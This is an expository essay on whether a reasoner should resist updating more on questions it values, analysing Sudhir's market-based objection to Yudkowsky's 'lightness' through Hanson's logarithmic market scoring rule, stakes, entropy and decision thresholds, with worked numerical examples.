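# Should a reasoner resist updating more on questions it values information about?

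## The claim against lightness and the market rule behind it

Belief updating is the revision of a probability when evidence arrives. Bayes's rule, the standard account of updating, combines a reasoner's prior probability with the strength of the evidence to give a new probability. The reasoner is whoever holds the belief and pays for information, and may be a person, a market operator or an AI system. Bayes's rule does not take into account how much the reasoner cares about the question. A doctor who badly needs to know whether a patient is ill and a clerk who only files the test result should reach the same probability if they started with the same one and trust the test equally.

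Caring about a question matters when a reasoner decides which evidence to gather. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better a reasoner expects to do by learning something before it decides. The doctor values a second test enough to pay for it, while the clerk does not. In December 2024 Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir argued that the more a reasoner values information on a question, the more it should resist changing its mind. The opposite might seem natural, since someone who pays for a second test ought to listen to it, which suggests that the people who most want information should also be the readiest to change their minds.

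### Lightness and Sudhir's objection

Sudhir was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence whose 2006 essay lists twelve virtues of rationality. The third is lightness, which Yudkowsky describes as letting evidence blow you about like a leaf and surrendering to the truth as quickly as you can. He warns against the rearguard retreat, in which a person gives up each foot of ground only when forced to and feels cheated afterwards. The first virtue is curiosity, which he describes as an itch to be rid of one's own ignorance. He therefore treats wanting to know and yielding quickly as parts of the same temperament.

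Under the tenth virtue in the same essay, precision, Yudkowsky asks that each piece of evidence shift a belief by exactly the right amount, "neither more nor less", and he refers the reader to probability theory for that amount. Lightness is therefore not advice to believe whatever one heard last. The leaf image describes how willingly and quickly a reasoner should update. The size of the update is a separate matter, because a reasoner can update slowly by the right amount or quickly by too much.

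Sudhir's reply, a post of a few sentences dated 2 December 2024, calls lightness wrong. He pictures the mind as an automated betting market. When a new question Q comes up, the mind sets aside a subsidy for it, b(Q), whose size reflects how much the mind would value a little more information on Q. Sources then trade in this market. A source is anything that acts to move the belief, including documents, other people, and the mind's own heuristics and habits of thought. In the kind of market Sudhir chose, the larger b(Q) is, the more it costs a source to shift the probability. A mind that gives way to a light push must therefore have set b(Q) low because it placed little value on learning more about Q, so Sudhir concludes that lightness "implies disinterest in the question".

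He predicts from this that each source will generally have less influence on a question the mind values, since it may not have enough wealth, meaning influence over later beliefs, to push the belief far. A source that does push it far risks more. An adviser who sways someone on a very important question should therefore lose more influence over that person if wrong, and gain more if right, than one who sways them on a minor question. One reader objected that obstinacy makes a person more prone to motivated reasoning.

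All of this rests on a property of one particular market design, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) of the economist Robin Hanson.

### From honest forecasts to a market

Suppose a contract in a betting market pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks the claim is 70% likely, and who is indifferent to risk, should buy the contract at any price below 70 cents and sell it at any price above. If the price settles at 70 cents and nobody wants to trade further, 70% is a reasonable estimate of the traders' collective belief.

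One can also ask a forecaster for a probability and pay her for accuracy. The difficulty is choosing a payment that gives her no reason to misreport her belief. Suppose she receives $1 multiplied by the probability she gave to the outcome that happened. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, she expects 58 cents (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). She expects 70 cents if she reports 100%, so she exaggerates. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the forecast she believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

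The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It pays b·log(r), where log is the natural logarithm, r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and b is a positive number that scales the payment. If b is 1, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects −0.61 from reporting 70%, −0.69 from reporting 50% and −0.76 from reporting 90%. These values are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, but an operator can add a constant to every payment without changing which report is best.

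An honest forecaster's expected score is minus b times the entropy of her belief. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A 50/50 question has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit, and a question at 80% has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Learning something therefore raises the forecaster's expected score by b times the entropy it removes, which is why Sudhir interprets b as a price in *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*.

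So far the rule deals with one forecaster. With ten forecasters, the operator pays ten times for ten different numbers and has no good formula for merging them. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, reports a result from the literature on pooling opinions that any two of three reasonable-looking conditions force the pooled opinion to be a copy of one person's. Betting markets do merge opinions, but they need people on both sides of a bet. If one person knows something about an event and all the others know that they themselves know nothing about it, nobody should take the other side, so that person's information never enters the market. More generally, one trader's winnings are another's losses, so rational traders with no risks to hedge should not bet against each other at all.

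Hanson's remedy was to let people share a scoring rule in sequence. The operator posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability at any time if they agree to pay the previous person what that person's report earns under the rule. Once the truth is known, whoever moved the probability from p to r receives b·log(r) − b·log(p), where p and r are the old and new probabilities of the outcome that occurred. People can't change the report they are replacing, so they maximise their expected payment by reporting honestly. Because the operator puts money in, someone who knows better than the current probability can expect a profit without finding another person to take the other side of the bet.

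The difference can be negative, so Hanson requires each person to show that they can cover the loss, for example by depositing the most they could lose, which is the source's stake. Hanson (2007) later explains, in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, how the estimate settles. Anyone may change it, but doing so can mean taking on more risk, and eventually nobody wants to change it further until new information arrives.

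### How a trade works

An operator can run the same mechanism by selling shares, each of which pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Write q for the number of shares sold of each outcome. The operator keeps a running total called the cost function,

C(q) = b·log(Σ exp(q/b)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a share at any moment is exp(q/b) for its outcome divided by the sum of that quantity over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1 and behave as probabilities. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, derive this formula from the logarithmic rule by requiring that a trader earn the same profit under either description, whatever happens.

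If a yes-or-no question has b set at $100 and a starting belief of 50%, a source that thinks the right figure is 80% buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 80 cents. In a two-outcome LMSR, the surplus of "yes" shares over "no" shares equals b times the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The log-odds are 0 at 50% and about 1.3863 at 80%, so the source must buy 138.63 shares. The cost function rises from $69.31 to $160.94, and the source pays the difference, $91.63. This averages about 66 cents a share because the price rises from 50 to 80 cents as the source buys.

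If the claim is true, the shares pay $138.63 and the source makes $47.00. If it is false, the shares are worthless and the source loses its $91.63. Hanson's rule gives the same amounts directly, as $100·log(0.8/0.5) and $100·log(0.2/0.5). *Logarithmic market scoring* (2024) proves that they match in general by adding up the price over a continuous run of tiny purchases. Given its own estimate of 80%, the source expects to make $19.27, which is $100 times the drop in entropy from 50% to 80%.

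If b is raised to $200, the source must buy twice as many shares to reach 80%, its stake rises to $183.26, and its profit if right rises to $94.00. Doubling b doubles both what the operator offers for the information and what a source must risk to deliver it. A source with only $100 could take the belief to 80% in the smaller market but would have to stop before 80% in the larger one.

With several sources, each pays to move the probability from where the previous one left it. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, give the example of a market on whether a hurricane will make landfall in Florida in 2026, with b at 1 and a starting probability of 50%. The first trader buys one "yes" share for 62 cents, which raises the probability to 73%. The second buys two for $1.73, which raises it to 95%. The third thinks this is too high and buys one "no" share for 8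 cents, which lowers it to 88%. The operator has now collected $2.43. If a hurricane makes landfall, the operator owes $3 and loses 57 cents; if not, it owes $1 and keeps $1.43.

The operator's loss has a ceiling. Each person pays off the one before, so the intermediate payments cancel and the operator's loss depends only on the starting belief and the last report. The loss is greatest when the last report gives probability 1 to the truth. For a question that starts at 50/50, this maximum is b·ln 2, or $69.31 when b is $100, however many people trade. For n equally likely outcomes it is b·ln n. The maximum is higher when the starting belief is uneven. If one answer starts at 80% and traders become certain of the other, which started at 20%, the operator loses $160.94. But the operator gives that only a 20% chance, and Hanson shows that when traders end up certain of the truth, the operator's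 expected loss is b times the entropy of the starting belief, here $50.04.

Chen and Pennock treat this loss as the cost of gathering information. Wang and Yu describe the choice of b as a trade-off, since b governs both how fast the price moves when people buy and how much the operator can lose. An operator who wants to spend little must accept a price that jumps at small bets. Sudhir applies this constraint to minds. Not every prediction market uses this rule. Polymarket, which Wang and Yu list as the leader in global volume, matches buyers with sellers through an order book, so the cost of moving the price depends on the offers other traders have posted.

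### What "resisting" can mean

In ordinary speech, "resisting updating" can mean several things. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a 50% probability, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the new probability is 80%.

The reasoner may require a source to risk more to move the belief by a given amount, which is what raising b does. In the market, "resistance" means the size of that stake. Moving the belief from 50% to 80% took a stake of $91.63 in the smaller market above and $183.26 in the larger one. In both, a source with enough money and enough confidence in the evidence moves the belief all the way to 80%.

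The final belief may instead stay nearer its start, at 65%, say. We can't infer the reason from that result alone. The source may have run out of money, or it may have disliked the risk. A belief can also stay put without obstinacy. If a second, equally strong piece of evidence points the other way, Bayes's rule returns the reasoner to 50%.

Finally, the reasoner may give evidence less weight than Bayes's rule does. Someone who counts only half of the evidence's strength in log-odds, 0.69 instead of 1.39, ends at 67%. By the standard of Bayes's rule this is a mistake, however important the question is.

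Sudhir's formula for the cost of moving a belief covers only how much a source must stake. He also predicts that each source will have less influence on where beliefs end up, but this follows from the formula only if sources are often too poor to pay. Yudkowsky demands that a reasoner update by exactly the right amount, which rules out underweighting evidence, but he doesn't address how much a source should have to risk. They disagree about how far a belief should move only if a higher stake leaves the reasoner with a different belief from the one Bayes's rule would give.

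## Setting the price paid for information

To apply the argument against lightness, a reasoner has to assign a number to b, which *Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir's Shortform* equates with the mind's "marginal value for information" on the question. For a given b, the logarithmic rule determines how much a source earns for information. That amount can differ widely from what the information is worth to the reasoner, which depends on how the reasoner will use it.

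### Why b is a price per nat

Let X be the answer to the question and p(x) the probability that a source gives to each possible answer x. An honest report, which is the source's best one under the logarithmic rule, earns on average

b·Σ p(x)·log p(x) = −b·H(X),

where H(X) is the entropy of the source's belief about X.

Now suppose the source can learn something else, Y, before it reports. If Y turns out to be y, an honest report earns −b·H(X|Y=y) in expectation. The source does not know in advance which y it will see, so it averages over the possibilities and gets −b·H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X after learning Y. Learning Y therefore adds

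b·H(X) − b·H(X|Y) = b·I(X;Y).

The last term, I(X;Y), is the mutual information between X and Y, which is the average drop in the entropy of one from learning the other. So b is the price of one nat, and a bit costs about 0.69b. The result also holds in the market, where a source must pay the score of the report it replaces. This is because the average payment is the same whether or not the source learns Y.

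Suppose a question starts at 50% and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Either result lowers the entropy by 0.193 nats, so with b at $100 a source that runs the test earns $19.27 on average, as in the earlier trade from 50% to 80%. If the test costs $5 to run, a source that is indifferent to risk will run it only if 0.193b is more than $5, so b must be above about $26.

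### Whether a source will do the research

Below $26, the source still has an incentive to report its belief honestly but none to improve it. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) illustrates this distinction with an investor who hires an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. A proper rule may pay the analyst too little to cover the research, and different proper rules can offer very different gains. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that, when payments are capped, the logarithmic rule gives the strongest incentive to do research in some settings and the quadratic rule does in others. So the logarithmic rule is not always the best way to buy research, although its price is unusually simple.

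How much research a source does at a given b also depends on how its costs rise. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026) assumes that research costs a trader a fixed amount per nat of mutual information. Under the logarithmic rule, that assumption makes research all-or-nothing. If a nat costs the source $60 and b is $100, the source gains $40 on every nat and should continue until it knows the answer. If a nat costs $110, it should not start. More often, research gets harder as it goes on, and a source continues until the next nat would cost it b. If sources are indifferent to risk, an operator who sets b equal to the value of one more nat therefore gets research up to the point where another nat would cost more than it is worth.

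Many sources are averse to risk. Liu and Saona measure this caution by the sure payment that a source would accept in place of a risky one. For a risky payment Z, that sure payment is −(1/θ)·log E[exp(−θZ)], where E is the expected value and a larger θ means a more cautious source. Suppose θ = 0.01 per dollar, so that the source would pay about $43 to avoid an even bet to win or lose $100. With b at $100, this source values the 80% test at $10.54 instead of $19.27, even if it trades as well as it can. Doubling b raises the value only to $14.38, because the source also takes larger risks in the larger market. The value never exceeds $22.31, however large b is. The source now needs a b of about $33 to run a test costing $5, and it won't run a test costing $25 at any b.

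The source's time horizon also matters. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) states that a trader in an LMSR will move the price to its own belief if it is indifferent to risk and cares only about its payoff in the current round. A trader that expects to trade again may have reason to delay doing so.

### What the operator pays in total

Suppose the first result has moved the belief to 80% or 20%, and a second source then runs another test of the same accuracy, with errors independent of the first. The second test lowers the entropy by a further 0.126 nats on average, so at b = $100 its source earns an average of $12.65, compared with $19.27 for the first. If the second test also costs $5, b must be at least about $40 to cover that cost. A third source that only repeats the first result earns nothing.

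According to Hanson, the operator expects to pay least if it opens the market at its own belief. If it then accepts the last report as its new belief, it expects to pay b times the fall in entropy from the first report to the last. For the two tests, this is $31.92, the sum of the two payments. An operator that believes 80% but opens at 50% expects to pay an extra $19.27 for information it already has.

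The rule holds on average over the possible results. When the second test contradicts the first, the belief goes from 80% back to 50% and the entropy rises, but given the new belief, the operator still expects to pay the second source $22.31 rather than collect money from it. When the tests agree, it expects to pay $8.10. The tests disagree 32% of the time, so the average is still $12.65. Each payment is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a piece of news moves a belief. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, explain that the expected divergence always equals the expected fall in entropy, although a single piece of news can raise the entropy.

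They also show that a seller paid by this measure cannot expect to gain by withholding news or releasing it in instalments. If payment were instead based on the plain distance between the old and new probabilities, a seller could earn more by splitting one report into several.

That result concerns one seller who eventually reveals everything. With several sources, the order in which they reveal information can greatly affect what each earns. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins landed the same way up. The first coin alone leaves the belief at 50%, so the person who checks it earns nothing. Someone who knows that result and then checks the second coin earns the full $69.31. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes how traders reveal early when their information overlaps with what others have, and delay when it gains value from being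 combined with other people's. The total payment is the same in either case, but the price per nat does not divide it according to how much each source contributed to the answer.

Asking linked questions together costs less than asking them separately. Hanson shows that, for a fixed b, asking about every combination of several events costs no more in expectation than asking about each event on its own. If rain is 50% likely on Monday and on Tuesday, and the two days match 80% of the time, two separate markets with b at $100 could cost $138.63 in expectation, while a joint market could cost at most $119.35, because Monday's weather is already evidence about Tuesday's.

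An operator can also overpay for information that would have arrived anyway. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) shows that lowering b proportionally reduces what the operator offers for any further change of belief. The operator can therefore cut the price once the information is public.

### Choosing b from a decision

To decide how high b should be, the operator has to know what it would do with the answer. Suppose a doctor values treating an ill patient at $500 and puts the harm of treating a healthy one at $500, with no gain or loss if she does not treat. If the patient has a 50% chance of being ill, her expected gain from treating is zero. If she first gets the result of the 80% test, she treats only after a positive result, and then expects to gain 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $500 = $300. A positive result comes half the time, so the test is worth $150 to her. A free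 test could not lower her expected payoff, and the statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds for any reasoner who updates by Bayes's rule.

A source will run the $5 test if b is above $26, and the doctor comes out ahead as long as b is below about $778, where the expected payment equals the test's $150 value to her. If she knows the test costs the source $5, she should offer just over $26. If she doesn't know the cost, she has to weigh the chance of getting the test done against the risk of paying too much. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $150. Her best offer is then an expected payment of $75, or a b of about $389. A source whose test costs $100 will refuse that offer, even though the test is worth $150 to her.

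*Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers* (Tetlock and Hahn, 2007) finds a similar shortfall in a fuller model. A farmer must decide how much effort to put into planting, and the right amount depends on rainfall. Weather experts can buy better forecasts at a rising cost. The farmer sets up a private market in rainfall contracts and chooses how strongly the price responds to the experts' orders. The market is not an LMSR, but making the price less responsive, and so the market more liquid, has much the same effect as raising b. It lets experts trade more on what they know before the price moves against them.

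A market maker that had to break even would refuse to run this market, since everyone who wanted to trade would know more than it did. The experts would then have nobody to trade against and would do no research. The farmer accepts a loss because the price improves her planting decisions. In Tetlock and Hahn's solution, her expected loss is exactly twice what the experts spend on research. Each expert knows his orders move the price, so he limits his trading and keeps a profit beyond his costs. The farmer has to pay that profit too, and she buys less information than would be best for her and the experts combined. With one expert, she gets half the socially best amount, measured by the precision of his forecast. As the number of experts grows, this share approaches 79.4%.

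Suppose a perfect rainfall forecast would be worth $100 to the farmer and would cost the only expert $50 to produce. The farmer chooses a market in which the expert removes half of the uncertainty (the variance) about rainfall. Her planting improves by $50, and she loses $25 to him in the market. He spends $12.50 of that on research and keeps the rest. Together they gain $37.50, which is $12.50 less than the $50 they would have gained from a perfect forecast.

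The model also bears on whether valuing information calls for resistance. Suppose the farmer values forecasts more because she has more land. Tetlock and Hahn's equations then imply that, with one expert, doubling the land doubles the liquidity she should provide, unless the expert already knows the answer perfectly. This is the relationship Sudhir describes. But suppose she values forecasts more because rainfall has become harder to predict. Her subsidy rises, while the market becomes no more liquid with one expert and less liquid with several. (Rainfall then varies more, so a given price movement covers less of the possible range.)

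An LMSR operator's total payment can grow in the same two ways. The operator can pay more per nat, which raises b, or run a market on a question with more nats to buy, which leaves b unchanged. Sudhir's claim is about the price per nat, so on this argument, a reasoner that wants to investigate a question only because it knows little about it has no reason to make its belief harder to move.

The farmer's own estimate still moves as far as the expert's information warrants, even though the price does not. With one expert, the price moves only half that far, which is how he makes his profit. The farmer knows this and plants as if the price had moved twice as far as it did.

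All of these results treat liquidity as a way to buy research. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), which tests improvements to a prediction market in 40 simulated worlds, suggests that liquidity may deserve attention before the information itself. In those worlds, making liquidity ideal adds 0.37 to the market's overall score if it is the first improvement and nothing if it is the last. Better information adds 0.33 if it comes last but only 0.09 if it comes first, when the market cannot yet make use of it.

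### Information that cannot change the choice

The doctor's $150 came from one test at one starting belief, and the value of news does not rise in proportion to the nats it carries. Frankel and Kamenica define the value of a piece of news as the expected payoff of the choice made after it, minus that of the choice the reasoner would have made without it, both judged by the new belief. In a choice between acting and not acting, news has value only if it moves the belief across the threshold at which the better action changes. With the threshold at 50%, news that moves the doctor's belief from 49% to 90% is worth $400 to her, but news that moves it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing, since she would have treated anyway. At b = $100 per nat, a source would expect $38.43 for the first move and $35.23 for the second.

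The second test has the same defect. After a positive first result, the doctor's credence is 80%. Another positive would raise it to 94%, and a negative would lower it to 50%, where treating is still no worse than not treating. Neither result would give her a reason to change her mind about treatment, so the test is worth nothing to her, but she expects to pay $12.65 for it.

She did not necessarily waste the money. Two further tests together are worth $48 to her, because if both come back negative, they lower her probability to 20% and she avoids giving a harmful treatment. Frankel and Kamenica note that their measure values a piece of news in isolation and leaves out how it combines with other news. Someone who pays per nat pays for steps towards a change of mind, including steps that turn out to lead nowhere. But a doctor who knows she will stop after two tests should not pay for the second.

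For some reasoners the nat is the right unit. Frankel and Kamenica show that entropy measures the loss from not knowing when the decision is to report a probability and the logarithmic scoring rule determines the payoff. The nat also suits a reasoner who faces many yes-or-no choices with different thresholds, provided that thresholds near 0% and 100% are much more common than those in the middle. The required weight on a threshold r is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. If all thresholds are equally common, the value of settling a question is instead proportional to the variance of the belief, as it is for Tetlock and Hahn's farmer. In that case, if b is set so that settling a 50/50 question gets the right value, settling one that starts at 1% gets about twice the value it should.

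A doctor with a single treatment to decide on could avoid much of this waste by using a scoring rule suited to that decision. A reasoner that forms a belief before knowing how it will be used cannot do this, and it will use the belief in decisions with many different thresholds. A price per nat is then a reasonable approximation, though it gives a lot of weight to the difference between nearly certain and certain.

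## Working out what it costs a source to move the belief

The same b that sets the price of a nat determines what a source must put at risk. Suppose a source raises the probability of a claim from p to p′. If the claim is true, Hanson's rule pays the source b·ln(p′/p). If it is false, the source has lowered the probability of what actually happened from 1 − p to 1 − p′, and it owes

b·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

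This is the most it can lose, so it is the stake. A source that lowers the probability loses if the claim is true, and its stake is

b·ln(p/p′).

Sudhir's post gives the cost as b times the minimum of these two logarithms, but it should be the maximum. One of the logarithms is always negative, because any move that makes one outcome more likely makes the other less likely. With b at $100, a push from 50% to 80% gives $91.63 for the first expression and −$47.00 for the second. The $91.63 is what the source stands to lose, and the −$47.00 is its potential winnings with the sign reversed. The error doesn't affect Sudhir's argument, because the correct expression also grows in proportion to b.

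When a source pushes the belief up, its stake depends only on the factor by which it reduces the probability that the claim is false. Halving that probability requires a stake of b·ln 2, or $69.31 when b is $100. This stake moves the belief from 50% to 75%, from 75% to 87.5%, or from 98% to 99%, but the possible winnings fall from $40.55 for the first of these moves to $1.02 for the last. No finite stake moves the belief to 100%.

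A source that moves the belief back from 80% to 50% risks $47.00 to win $91.63, the reverse of the original bet's terms. If the claim is false, the first source's loss exactly covers the second source's winnings. *information markets 2 optimally shaped reward bets* describes this as making whoever supplies false information pay the person who corrects it.

### Risk and expected profit

A source that believes the claim is 80% likely doesn't expect to lose $91.63 by pushing the belief from 50% to 80%. It expects to gain $19.27, because it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning $47.00. In general, a source that believes q and moves the probability from p to q expects a profit of b times

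q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called the relative entropy of q with respect to p, and it is positive whenever q differs from p. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* defines the operator's utility for a belief as the largest profit a trader with that belief can expect, on the grounds that the amount an operator offers to pay should reflect the information's value to the operator.

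The cost of changing a mind, as Sudhir calls it, is therefore a risk that the source bears, and a well-informed source earns money on average for bearing it. A source expects to lose money only if it pushes the belief well past what it thinks is true, as a manipulator does. If it pushes from 50% to 80% while believing 50%, it expects to lose $22.31. It would expect to break even on the same push if it believed 66.1%, which matches the average price of about 66 cents it pays per share.

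Raising b increases the stake and the winnings by the same factor, so it holds back only sources that can't cover the larger loss or that dislike the larger risk.

### How far a fixed stake reaches

Suppose a source can afford to lose w and no more. Solving the formula for the new probability gives the furthest it can push upward:

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)·e^(−w/b).

A $10 stake can raise a belief from 50% to 81.6% when b is $10, which closes 63% of the distance to certainty. When b is $100, the same stake raises it only to 54.8% and closes 9.5% of the distance. A stake of w can lower a belief that starts at p no further than p·e^(−w/b). If the belief starts at 80% and b is $100, $10 can raise it to 81.9% or lower it to 72.4%, so a source with limited money can lower a confident belief further than it can raise it.

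The formula sets only an upper limit on how far a source will move the price. A source that believes 60% will stop at 60%, and at b = $10 it needs to risk only $2.23 to get there from 50%. On a yes-or-no question, a source with too little money moves the price directly towards its belief but stops short of it, according to *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012). Two sources with $5 each and the same belief can together move the price as far as one with $10.

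With more than two possible answers, a source with too little money can end up moving a probability away from its own belief. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, trace how prices change as a trader's budget grows, and they rederive an earlier result that the price need not move towards the trader's belief. Suppose three candidates each start at 33.3%, b is $100, and a source believes their chances are 60%, 35% and 5%. If it can lose at most $10, it can't lower any candidate below 30.2%. Its most profitable trade lowers the second and third candidates to 30.2% and raises the first to 39.7%. The second candidate's probability falls, although the source thinks it was already too low. With a budget of $190, the source would have moved all three probabilities to match its beliefs.

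### Why the price and the resistance rise together

The link between paying for information and resisting change holds for every proper scoring rule that an operator can turn into a market, not just the logarithmic one.

Let G(p) be the score that a source with belief p expects from an honest report. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains how to recover the whole rule from G by drawing the tangent to its graph at the reported probability r. The height of the tangent at 1 is the payment if the claim is true, and its height at 0 is the payment if it is false:

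- If true: G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)
- If false: G(r) − r·G′(r)

The difference between the two payments is G′(r), the slope of the graph. A "yes" share pays $1 more if the claim is true than if it is false, so reporting r amounts to holding G′(r) "yes" shares. To move the price a little, a source must change its holding by the change in the slope. The number of shares it needs per unit of price movement is therefore G″(p), the curvature of the graph. Chen and Pennock use this number as their measure of liquidity.

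The same curvature determines what information earns. Suppose a source starts with belief p and may learn something that would change it. Its possible new beliefs must average p, since otherwise it should already have changed its mind. If the graph of G were a straight line, the average score after learning would equal the score before, and the information would earn nothing. The more the graph curves upward, the more the source gains on average. For a small piece of information, the gain is approximately

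½·G″(p)·(variance of the new belief).

For the logarithmic rule, G″(p) = b/(p(1 − p)). At 50%, with b at $100, this equals 400, so moving the price by one percentage point takes about four shares. A weak test that is right 55% of the time moves the belief to 55% or 45%, a variance of 0.0025. Under the formula, the test is worth 50 cents, and the exact calculation gives almost the same figure. Doubling the curvature would double both the payment for this test and the number of shares a source would have to buy to move the price by a given amount.

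The stake follows from the number of shares. A "yes" share costs p and becomes worthless if the claim is false, so a small upward move puts p·G″(p) at risk per unit of movement. Adding this up from p to p′ with the logarithmic curvature gives b·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)), the formula above. (When *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) associates higher curvature with prices that move more easily, it means the curvature of the cost function, which is the reciprocal of G″.)

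*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) derives the same relationship from the operator's side, for markets in which news arrives continuously. At each moment, the operator loses money to informed traders at a rate equal to half the curvature times the rate at which news adds variance to the price. To lose less money on the same news at a given level of belief, the operator must let trades move the price more easily there.

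The argument assumes that sources are indifferent to risk. If a source instead has risk aversion θ, on the measure that Liu and Saona use, a small piece of information in the logarithmic market is worth only 1/(1 + θb) as much to it, even if it trades as well as it can. If θ is 0.01 per dollar, raising b from $100 to $200 doubles the stake for any given move but raises what the source would pay for the information by only a third.

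### Where to put the resistance

The logarithmic rule is one way to distribute curvature between 0% and 100%. Chen and Pennock prove that if two different operators have the same maximum loss, neither can offer more liquidity than the other at every price. They compare the logarithmic rule with a market maker that keeps the expected logarithm of its wealth constant. If both start at 50% and can lose at most $69.31, moving the price at 50% takes 4 shares per percentage point under the logarithmic rule and 2.8 under the other. At 99%, it takes 101 under the logarithmic rule and 352 under the other.

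The cheapest way for an operator to guarantee a minimum amount of liquidity at every probability is to keep liquidity constant, as the quadratic rule does. To guarantee at least 4 shares per percentage point, an operator must risk $50 under the quadratic rule and $69.31 under the logarithmic rule. The extra $19.31 buys more resistance towards 0% and 100%.

An operator can also put all the resistance at a single belief. Wang and Yu report that when payments are capped and the operator knows how research could change the source's belief, a V-shaped G with its point at the starting belief gives the strongest incentive to do the research. In a market that starts at 50%, this amounts to letting the source bet a fixed sum at even odds on either answer. If the operator's maximum loss is again $69.31, a source that runs a test with 80% accuracy expects to earn $41.59, more than twice the $19.27 it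 would earn under the logarithmic rule. But once the belief has reached 80%, the operator pays nothing for evidence that would raise it to 94%.

### A rule built for one decision

The V shape also arises when the operator makes a single yes-or-no decision. Wang and Yu explain how to turn any such decision into a proper scoring rule. The operator acts on the reported probability and pays the source whatever the action turns out to be worth.

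For the doctor who gains or loses $500 by treating, the expected payoff is zero up to a 50% probability of illness, then rises in a straight line to $500 at 100%. It has no curvature except at 50%, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1,000. Under a rule built from this payoff, a source can move her belief from 10% to 49%, or from 51% to 99%, without risking or earning anything. To move it from 49% to 51%, the source must buy 1,000 shares at 50 cents each. It risks $500, the harm she would do by treating a healthy patient, and could win $500, the good she would do by treating an ill one. A source with only $200 could buy 400 shares, which would leave the price at 50 cents.

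The amount a source risks need not equal the amount it can win. In an example from Wang and Yu, a traveller values riding at 4 whatever the weather, and walking at 10 if it is clear and 2 if it snows. She should ride if the probability of snow is above 75%. A source that persuades her to ride must risk 6, which is what she loses by riding on a clear day, and can win 2. A source that persuades her to walk risks 2 and can win 6. Under a rule of this kind, a source risks as much as the reasoner would lose by following its advice if that advice were wrong.

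If the doctor paid the source the full value of its advice, she would gain nothing herself, but she can scale the payments down. If she passes on a tenth of her gains and losses, a source must stake $50 to move her belief across the threshold. The 80% test then earns its source $15 on average, which still covers a cost of $5.

Under a rule with this shape, a source that believes 80% does just as well by reporting 51% or 99%, so the doctor learns only which side of the threshold the source's belief is on. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* describes the extreme case, a market on a question whose answer no longer has any value to the operator, where a trader can switch the price to 0 or 1 "at essentially no cost and with no ability to profit".

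Sources may also hold information back. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove that if traders' signals complement each other strongly enough, every trader delays revealing their own as long as possible. The doctor's rule can make signals complementary. For example, the two further tests are worth $48 to her together and nothing apart. The logarithmic rule would pay for each test separately.

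### What this does to the original claim

A reasoner with several decisions to make can combine scoring rules that each have a single threshold. Every proper scoring rule is a mixture of these, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the weight on each threshold as the curvature G″ at that probability. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that equal weights produce the quadratic rule. If a reasoner chooses its rule to fit its decisions, the resistance at each probability measures how much is at stake in the decisions that change there.

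Sudhir's link between valuing information and resisting change therefore also holds outside the logarithmic market, but it applies to particular changes of belief rather than to a question as a whole. The doctor may care a lot whether her patient is ill and still let a casual remark lower her probability from 95% to 55%, because she would treat the patient at either figure. Her readiness to update shows only that the difference between those figures doesn't affect her decision.

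That holds only if she will receive no more evidence. Suppose the remark was worthless and the 80% test then comes back negative. If she had stayed at 95%, Bayes's rule would take her to 83% and she would rightly go on treating, but because the remark had moved her to 55%, it takes her to 23% and she stops. The drop to 55% did no harm at the time, but it discarded evidence she needed later. So a reasoner that expects to learn more has a reason to keep some resistance across the whole range, even where no decision currently depends on it.

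## Predicting where the belief ends up

Raising b increases what a source must risk to move the belief by a given amount, but it doesn't determine where the belief will be when trading stops. With some sources, the final belief is the same at every b, while with others a high b keeps it near where it started. A higher b can also move the belief further, because at a lower b nobody would have done the research.

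### Sources that are indifferent to risk

A risk-neutral source with plenty of money moves the price to its own belief whatever b is, because b scales its possible winnings and losses by the same factor.

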